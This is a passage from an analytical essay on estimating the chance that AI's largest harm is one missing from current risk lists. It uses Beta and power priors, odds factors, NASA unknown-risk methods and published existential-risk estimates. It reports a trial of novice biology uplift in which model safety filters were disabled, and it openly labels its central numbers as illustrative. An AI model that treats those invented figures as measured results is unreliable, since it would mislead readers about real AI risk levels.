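Slow harms are the most serious gap for anyone setting a prior. Williams and Scurrell argue that harms such as lost skills and emotional dependence build up over months and are hard to trace to a cause. They suggest that young professionals who rely on AI may never develop good judgment, but say that nobody has studied this systematically. Few people are watching for slow harms either. Even among AI medical tools registered with the FDA, only 9% have a plan for monitoring after release.

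The most common recorded AI harms, such as crashes, scams and false information, were already on people's lists. This is mild evidence that AI's largest harm over the next year or two will be a listed one. It is much weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because a slow, unlisted harm would have left few traces in the databases by now. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, and among medicines that later ran into safety problems, the first problem took a median of 4.2 years to emerge.

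### A listed risk still needs measuring

Listing a harm doesn't show how large it is. Few AI risks have had more attention than the possibility that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this risk in a real laboratory.

They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and chose their own methods and materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

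| Group | Forecast | Completed the core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI and internet | 27% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasts came from a survey of experts in the subject and people with strong forecasting records. Respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

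The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from AI. With nine in total, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% without it) and usually got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (substantial help).

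The trial also tested mid-2025 models, which are now well out of date. Newer models may give better advice, and people may have become better at using it. Hong and colleagues had the models' safety filters turned off, so the filters can't explain the poor results. The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial didn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist.

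So the forecasters in this case overestimated the size of an effect that researchers had already thought of. To measure how much current models help, somebody would have to repeat the trial with those models and either many more volunteers or tasks that more beginners can finish.

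## Calculating the prior and using it

Suppose someone chose eight past technologies in advance and found that, for five of them, no one had listed the dominant harm by the date of launch. Nobody has done this count, so these numbers are illustrative, as are the weights and factors that turn them into a prior for AI. The example shows how much each choice affects the prior.

### From eight cases to a probability

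Five misses in eight cases is 62.5%. Using the raw fraction as the prior is a problem because eight cases with no misses would give a prior of zero, which nobody should believe after so few cases. Statisticians avoid this by starting with a probability distribution over possible miss rates and updating it with the observed cases.

For yes-or-no data they often use a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a / (a + b). Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that the parameters work like "pseudo-counts", as if the analyst had already seen a cases of one kind and b of the other. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is therefore worth one imaginary technology, half a miss and half a success. Adding five misses and three successes gives

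Beta(0.5 + 5, 0.5 + 3) = Beta(5.5, 3.5),

with a mean of 5.5 / 9, or 61%. The distribution puts a 95% chance on a miss rate between 29% and 88%.

### Counting each case at a fraction of its weight

The 61% treats AI as a ninth technology of the same sort. Someone who doubts this can use a *power prior*, which medical statisticians use when they borrow results from an older trial. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) credits it to Ibrahim and Chen, who published it in 2000. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of five misses and three successes is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)³. The power prior raises that expression to a power w between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as multiplying both counts by w:

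Beta(0.5 + 5w, 0.5 + 3w).

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes the result as including only a fraction w of the old patients. If w is 0.2, the eight technologies count as 1.6 technologies.

| Weight on each past case | Distribution | Mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(5.5, 3.5) | 61% | 29% to 88% |
| 0.5 | Beta(3, 2) | 60% | 19% to 93% |
| 0.2 | Beta(1.5, 1.1) | 58% | 8% to 98% |
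| 0 | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.2% to 99.8% |

Cutting the weight by four fifths lowers the mean by only three points, but it widens the range so much that the range is almost useless. Doubting that old technologies resemble AI is a reason to be less sure of the miss rate, but a critic who thinks AI's forecasters will miss fewer harms needs a separate argument.

The odds at which someone should bet on an unlisted dominant harm depend on the mean, not the width of the range, but a wider range means they should update more on new evidence. Suppose researchers study one more technology, very similar to AI, and find that its dominant harm was on the lists. Someone who gave the eight cases full weight would lower their probability of an unlisted dominant harm from 61% to 55%, while someone who gave them a weight of 0.2 would lower it from 58% to 42%.

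The 50% in the last row comes entirely from the starting distribution, which is not neutral. An analyst who began with Beta(0.5, 4.5), which has a mean of 10%, would reach 42% at full weight but only 23% at a weight of 0.2. The less weight the analyst gives history, the more the answer depends on the starting distribution, so it is worth trying at least two.

Choosing the weight is the hard part, and critics of the method have complained about it. In medicine, analysts can set the weight partly by how well the new trial's results agree with the old ones. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, in typical cases, this approach never gives the old results full weight, even when the two sets of results agree and both are very large. Nobody has yet observed AI's dominant harm, so analysts have to set the weight for AI by judgment.

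The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a non-binding draft, but its approach to this kind of judgment would work here. As Ji summarises it, a company that borrows outside data should justify doing so, fix the method in advance, guard against a conflict between old and new data, and test how far the conclusion depends on the assumptions. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* runs that last test by repeating its analysis with different discounts on the older studies. Someone setting a prior for AI should likewise choose the weight before seeing how it affects the answer, then show the answer at other weights too.

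### Shifting the odds for scrutiny, breadth and speed

A lower weight suits a general doubt about the comparison. The arguments about AI's scrutiny, breadth and speed each push in a known direction, and the usual way to include them is to change the odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 61% means odds of 5.5 to 3.5, or 1.57. Bayes' theorem then says

new odds = old odds × (how common the feature is among misses / how common it is among successes).

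Suppose 40% of the technologies whose dominant harm was listed had received scrutiny like AI's, but only 10% of those whose dominant harm was missed. Because AI has had such scrutiny, we divide the odds that its dominant harm has been missed by 4, which gives 0.39, or a probability of 28%. Suppose also that breadth and speed like AI's are twice as common when the dominant harm was missed as when it was listed. That alone would double the odds to 3.14, a probability of 76%. With both adjustments, the odds are 0.79 and the probability is 44%.

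The same adjustments turn the original range of 29% to 88% into 17% to 79%. With a weight of 0.2 on the past cases, the range is 4% to 95%.

Nobody has collected the percentages that would justify a factor of 4 or 2, but the cases allow a cruder check. If AI-style scrutiny would have caught three of the five missed harms, the count becomes two misses in eight and the mean falls to 28%, the same as dividing the odds by 4. If it would have caught only one, the mean is 50%, and the right factor is about 1.6. So anyone who proposes a factor of 4 should be able to name three of the five misses that a well-funded team would probably have found with the science of the time. A factor of 8 requires four of the five, and CFCs could not be one of them.

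The factor for breadth and speed raises the odds instead. Doubling them is like turning slightly more than one of the three successes into a miss. To justify that, the analyst has to explain why forecasters who did list a technology's dominant harm would have overlooked it if the technology had had as many uses as AI and spread as fast.

| | No factor for breadth and speed | Odds × 2 | Odds × 4 |
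|---|---|---|---|
| No factor for scrutiny | 61% | 76% | 86% |
| Odds ÷ 2 | 44% | 61% | 76% |
| Odds ÷ 4 | 28% | 44% | 61% |
| Odds ÷ 8 | 16% | 28% | 44% |

Reporting only the 44% would hide how much it depends on the judgment about scrutiny. Two sensible people could easily differ by a factor of 2 on scrutiny, which is enough to move the 44% down to 28% or up to 61%.

An analyst can also easily count the same fact twice. If they have already recoded three misses as successes because a modern search would have caught them, dividing the odds by 4 applies the scrutiny argument a second time. Adding a factor for breadth to a miss rate that comes from electricity and computers counts breadth twice, because those technologies were broad too. A doubt that has already gone into the odds shouldn't also lower the weight.

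A less obvious overlap arises between the two factors. Multiplying them assumes that a search works equally well however broad the technology is, but AI's breadth probably makes searching harder. If the factor of 4 came from studying searches for harms in single-purpose products, it doesn't include that difficulty, so the increase for breadth is a separate consideration. But if the analyst estimated the factor from how AI researchers perform, it already includes the difficulty, and some of the increase would count it again.

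### Starting from medicines

We can also avoid arguing about the scrutiny factor by starting with a field where people already had to search for harms. Among new drugs, 71 of 222, or 32%, had a later safety event. Companies had tested all of them, so there is no reason to divide the odds for scrutiny. Doubling the odds for breadth and speed raises them from 0.47 to 0.94, which is a probability of 48%.

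That is close to the 44% from the other calculation, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because the analyst chose the factors. For example, a scrutiny factor of 2 in the first calculation would have given 61%.

The 32% also measures the wrong thing, since a later safety event needn't be a new kind of harm or the drug's largest one. If the analyst counts only the three drugs that left the market, doubling the odds gives less than 3%. That figure is no better, because a drug can do most of its harm in a way no one expected and still be worth prescribing. The share of drugs whose largest harm was missing from the documents at approval would match the prior, but finding it would take a lot of reading.

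The factor of 2 may be too small, because it also has to cover everything that makes AI's harms harder to find than a drug's.

The large number of drugs can give them too much influence, because a larger sample makes the drug figure more precise but no more relevant. At full weight, the 222 cases give a 95% range of about 26% to 38%. Even at a weight of 0.2, they count as 44 cases, far more than the 1.6 that the eight technologies contributed at the same weight. To give the drugs no more influence than those technologies, the analyst would have to use a weight below 0.01.

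### Estimates that people have published

A few researchers have estimated risks that nobody has listed. The best-known estimate is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at about 1 in 6 over the next 100 years. He put the chance from "unforeseen" human-caused risks at about 1 in 30, roughly a fifth of the total. Aird (2020) includes these estimates in a database of such figures.

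Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the other risks stay the same, changing the unforeseen risk by that much puts its share of the total between about 8% and 43%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird questions whether even a factor of 3 is too confident, and is surprised that Ord thought unforeseen risks about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

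Ord's fifth covers every human activity, and Ord gave "unaligned" AI a separate estimate of 1 in 10, so the fifth isn't a prior on unlisted harm from AI. Aird points out that it's unclear which kinds of AI disaster the 1 in 10 includes, so an unlisted AI harm could belong under either estimate or neither. The fifth also excludes harms humanity could recover from. But it is a clear example of giving unlisted risks their own line in a table, with a number other people can dispute.

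Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) did something similar by making "Unknown Consequences" one of its twelve risks. Accounts differ on the probability it gave this category. Aird reports a 0.5% chance over a century that civilisation collapses permanently or everyone dies, while another summary reports 0.1%. Besides unlisted risks, the category included some that people had thought of but considered very unlikely, such as contact with hostile aliens.

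The closest precedent for AI is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, to which 75 of 135 researchers replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median for "other" was 20% and the mean 25%, higher than for any of the five scenarios. Respondents disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

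The list had only five scenarios, and some respondents could describe the "other" scenarios they had in mind. Most of those had no public write-up at the time, so they would have been missing from most published lists even though the respondents had already thought of them. A few were variations on the five. Given a list of 24 broad risks, the same people would presumably have assigned much less probability to "other". However, people who see a list tend to assign too little probability to whatever is missing from it, as the mechanics did with their fault tree.

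### From the largest harm to the share of risk

The 44% is the chance that AI's largest harm is unlisted. Someone who has added up the listed risks of a particular disaster needs a different figure, the risk that the list leaves out. Everett and Dezfuli derive it from the total. If known and unknown causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

total = known + unknown − known × unknown.

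The last term is there because both could happen, and adding the two would count that case twice. Rearranging gives

unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known).

In their example, the known risk is 10% and the total risk is 30%. The unknown risk is 0.20 / 0.90, or 22%, and the completeness factor is 10 / 30, or one third.

The formula's estimate of the unknown risk is only as reliable as the figure used for the total risk, which has to come from somewhere other than the list. For a rocket, the total can come from the record of other rockets, but for AI, experts would have to supply it, and the result depends heavily on their estimate. With the known risk still at 10%, a total of 11% implies an unknown risk of about 1%, while a total of 50% implies about 44%.

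Everett and Dezfuli therefore replace the single figures with distributions. They give the known risk a standard deviation of 5 points and the total one of 10, and assume that the known and unknown risks are high or low together, as they might be if poor safety management made both worse. The unknown risk then averages 23%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. They also let the analysis change the estimate of the total. If a thorough assessment finds much less risk than expected, a high total should seem less likely, by an amount that depends on how complete people think the assessment is.

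Their method also takes successes into account. A machine with a 22% chance per use of failing from unknown causes has only an 8% chance of getting through ten uses without such a failure, so ten good runs are decent evidence that the unknown risk is lower. Those runs would hardly change a standard probabilistic risk assessment. For AI, the enormous number of chatbot conversations that ended without disaster is strong evidence against any unknown catastrophe that is likely in a single conversation, but very little evidence against a harm that takes ten years to develop or that only a more capable model could cause.

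An analyst who has no independent estimate of the total risk might borrow a margin ratio from NASA's study of rockets and reactors. If the known risk is 1% and the ratio is 4, unknown and underrated causes add 4%, for a total of 5%. The total would be 2% with a ratio of 1 and 10% with a ratio of 9.

Applying the ratio to AI is doubtful, because it came from machines with a clear definition of failure and assumes a full risk assessment, which a survey of AI experts is not. Multiplying by it can also give a total above 100% when the listed risk is large. If experts put the listed risk of some AI disaster at 25%, a ratio of 4 makes the total 125%. The ratio may still be useful as a warning, because a developer who reports a 1% risk and makes no allowance for unlisted causes is claiming to have done better than most of the engineers in NASA's study.

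### Alternatives to a single number

An analyst could give a range and check whether the decision is the same throughout it. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, apply this idea to a hypothetical nuclear waste store. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the chance that radiation exceeds a safety limit. The set of scenarios is complete enough if the highest risk the regulator would accept lies outside these bounds, because the remaining uncertainty can't change the verdict. Otherwise, more work is needed. The narrowest range they report runs from 3.3% to 86%, so the scenarios might not be enough.

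An agency working on AI might have money for only one of two programmes. The first targets listed harms. It would prevent the dominant harm 60% of the time if that harm is listed and never if it isn't. The second funds general precautions, such as being able to shut down systems quickly, and would work 30% of the time in either case. If u is the chance that the dominant harm is unlisted, the first programme succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − u) and the second with probability 0.3, so they are equally good when u is 50%. That is inside the range of 17% to 79%, so the agency has a reason to refine the prior. But if general precautions worked only 10% of the time, they would be better only when u was above 83%. That is outside the range, so the agency could fund the first programme without refining the prior.

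A more radical view is that unlisted harms shouldn't have a probability at all. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, revives the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who called everything an analysis had left out the "residual hypothesis". Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so if the analyst set aside too little for the residual, adding a new possibility lowers the probabilities of those already listed. A serious listed danger might then look less likely, and get less attention, only because someone had thought of another.

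Derbyshire expects analysts to set aside too little probability for unlisted harms, because people underestimate the likelihood of broad categories. For example, people asked how likely they are to be late tomorrow may give a lower figure than they would get by adding up the chances of oversleeping, hitting bad traffic and meeting a friend on the way.

Shackle's alternative was to ask how surprised someone would be if an outcome occurred, for example on a scale from 0 (perfectly possible) to 10 (impossible). The scores needn't add up to a fixed total, so the decision-maker can add a new harm without changing the other scores. The decision-maker then compares the most striking gain and the most striking loss that each choice could bring. Derbyshire cites a randomised trial in which people asked for *surprising* values imagined more extreme outcomes than people asked for values that were extreme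 but still probable. This result makes the method attractive for writing a risk list.

The theory is less helpful for deciding what to do about the residual. Most people would not be at all surprised to learn that today's lists miss some harm from AI, and they would say the same about almost any new technology. If they all score 0 for surprise, a government can't use the scores to decide which deserves more money. Derbyshire accepts that the theory doesn't replace risk analysis.

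One of Derbyshire's objections to probability also has less force here than it first seems. Someone who is sure that an urn holds only red and black balls gives yellow a probability of zero, and no calculation can correct this when a yellow ball appears. The Beta calculation avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes, listed and unlisted, and an unexpected harm counts as unlisted. The problem returns if the analyst wants to divide the 44% among particular harms that nobody has described.

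*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still uses numbers but separates randomness from ignorance. For example, you might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so the "Belief" that a star will come up is 17%. Two sides are known to be blank, so the "Plausibility" of a star is the remaining four in six, or 67%. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would put the probability at one in three. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know.

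The analyst can put the evidence from the eight technologies into the same form. Suppose they consider it only 20% reliable as a guide to AI. Then 12.5% of the weight supports an unlisted dominant harm (five eighths of 20%), 7.5% supports a listed one, and 80% is ignorance. Belief is 12.5% and Plausibility is 92.5%. A minister would see from these two figures how weak the evidence is, which might not be obvious from "58%".

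Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong the evidence is against it. The second question is more useful for unlisted harms, because answering it requires checking what anyone has done to show that the list is complete.

The method can give very different results when it combines the judgments of several experts. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that these figures are also "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

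### What a safety case should state

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NASA has been rewriting its rules around such arguments. In NASA's *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025) warn that a risk analysis can't establish safety by itself, because it may be incomplete, especially for a system still in development. They call for extra margin, redundancy and quality, beyond what the known risks require, to protect against causes that engineers have missed or underrated.

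A developer who applied the same thinking to AI would say more than that its list of threats is sufficient. It would state:

- which list it used, on what date, over what period, and how it would decide which harm was largest;
- how closely an entry has to match a harm to count;
- whether its figure is the chance that the dominant harm is unlisted or the share of risk from unlisted harms;
- which past cases it started from, how it coded them, and what weight it gave them;
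- each factor for scrutiny, breadth or speed, with the evidence for it and a note of anything the past cases already included;
- the results under other reasonable choices, and which decisions would change;
- which safeguards would still work against a harm that no one had named.

The last item matters most if the prior is high. For example, a company might say that it can withdraw a model within an hour, whatever the reason. Fast withdrawal doesn't help with a harm that has been building unnoticed for years, so the company should also say in its case who is looking for slow harms and how.

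Most of this could go in a short appendix, so that critics can change one input and see the result. If someone thinks the scrutiny factor should be 2 instead of 4, people can then discuss which of the old misses a modern search would have caught.

### What should change the prior

Under the NASA guidance, the builder of a spacecraft submits an updated safety case at every major review, and NASA records any requirement the project no longer meets. AI developers could do the same before each new model.

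When new evidence arrives, the analyst should multiply the odds that the dominant harm is unlisted by how much more likely the evidence is if that harm is unlisted than if it is listed. Suppose two groups list AI harms without seeing each other's work, and their lists barely overlap. If the analyst thinks this would happen 60% of the time when the dominant harm is missing from the published list and 30% of the time when it is there, the odds double, and the probability that the harm is missing rises from 44% to 61%.

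| New evidence | Effect on the chance that the dominant harm is unlisted |
|---|---|
| A proper count of technologies chosen in advance | Could go either way; it would replace the illustrative five in eight |
| Serious AI incidents that fit no entry on an older, frozen list | Up |
| Years of monitoring for slow harms that find nothing large outside the list | Down |
| Hundreds of new entries that are variations on old ones | Almost none |
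| Good evidence that a feared, listed harm is small | Up a little, though the total risk falls |

The prior rises in the last row because a listed harm that turns out to be minor, like one that governments prevent, gives the unlisted harms a better chance of coming first. A rising prior can therefore be good news, and a government shouldn't treat it as a measure of danger.

The Good–Turing estimate can help track new kinds of incident, but a hundred small surprises should move the prior less than one very large one.

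Adding a newly discovered harm to the list moves its probability from the unlisted harms to the listed ones, but the discovery may also be evidence about how many harms are still missing. Suppose the prior that the dominant harm is unlisted is 44%, and researchers find a harm that they think has a 4% chance of being the dominant one. Listing it lowers the prior to 40% if the discovery gives no evidence about what else is missing. That may be about right if a large team took two years to find the harm. But if three people found it in an afternoon, there are probably many more like it, and the prior for the longer list could reasonably be higher than 44%.
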